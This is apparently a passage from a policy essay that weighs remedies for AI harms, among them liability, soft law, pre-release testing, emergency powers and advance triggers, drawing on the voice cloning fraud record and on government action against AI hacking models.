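The response to AI hacking was much faster than the response to voice cloning, and parts of it came before serious harm. One reason is that Anthropic ran its models on its own servers and could switch them off, while nobody could have switched off a cloning model on a criminal's laptop. The voluntary steps were also the ones on the firmest legal ground. That is a problem for anyone hoping that public authorities will act early, because another company might have released the model.

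### Which remedies does the evidence support?

Technology-neutral rules have the best evidence behind them, including Kramer's fine and the British refunds. But a neutral rule can protect the wrong people, as Regulation E does, and most such rules apply only after someone has suffered a loss. They would not be enough for a capability whose first misuse could be catastrophic.

Liability seems to work when it falls on a company that officials can find and that can prevent the harm. The British payment firms that had received the most fraudulent payments cut them sharply, probably in part because they had to share the cost of refunds. xAI's decision not to offer voice cloning in Illinois suggests that sellers of AI tools respond to legal risk too. Nobody has tested this on a larger scale, because the FTC dropped its proposal to make suppliers liable. Liability would do little to deter an anonymous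 developer who publishes a model and disappears.

Marchant recommends **soft law**, meaning codes and standards that set expectations without legal force. In *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, he concedes that it is far from perfect but suggests it may be the worst form of governance "except for all the others". Britain's voluntary refund code partly supports that view, because it helped victims five years before the mandatory rule did. But the code did not bind banks that did not join, and OpenAI's advice to stop using voice authentication had little visible effect on banks.

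Voice cloning companies mostly policed themselves, and Consumer Reports found most of their consent checks weak. The White House Accord of September 29, 2026, tries a similar approach on a larger scale. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Six AI companies agreed to voluntary safety practices under the accord (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*).

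**Testing before release** would have been cheap for voice cloning companies, which could have run the Consumer Reports test themselves. But a test helps only if someone can act on a bad result, and the weakest products do not seem to have changed much after Consumer Reports tested them. Testing is most valuable for models that developers plan to publish, because they cannot withdraw those models later.

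**Standing emergency powers** would let officials act immediately and settle the details afterwards. The FCC's 48-hour ultimatum to Lingo after the fake Biden call was a limited version of this, and the banks' proposal for a 24-hour process would extend it. The June order against Anthropic was quicker but had fewer limits. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, reports that, according to Anthropic, the letter gave no specific national security reason.

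Rozenshtein argues that Congress should set clear standards and a defined process if the government is going to switch models on and off. Days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a power to block models that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism. Those limits seem sensible. The voice cloning record gives modest support for narrow emergency powers over companies that carry or sell something, but none for a general power over AI models, because nobody tried one.

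**Triggers fixed in advance** commit an institution to a specific action if a specific event happens. No agency set one for voice cloning, so this case can't show how well they work, but one would have helped in banking. In 2022, bank supervisors could have announced that if anyone publicly got into an account with a cloned voice, banks would have six months to require another check before moving money. The Lloyds test in February 2023 would have met that condition. Lloyds still offered voice authentication in November 2026.

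The choice of trigger event matters. A trigger based on total losses would not have worked, since the FBI published no figure for AI-related fraud until April 2026. A trigger as vague as "a dangerous capability" would invite an argument like the one Anthropic and the government had in June, just when officials needed to decide. A reporter getting into a bank account is much harder to dispute. Someone still has to think of the event beforehand, which was possible with voice cloning but would be difficult for a capability that surprises everybody.
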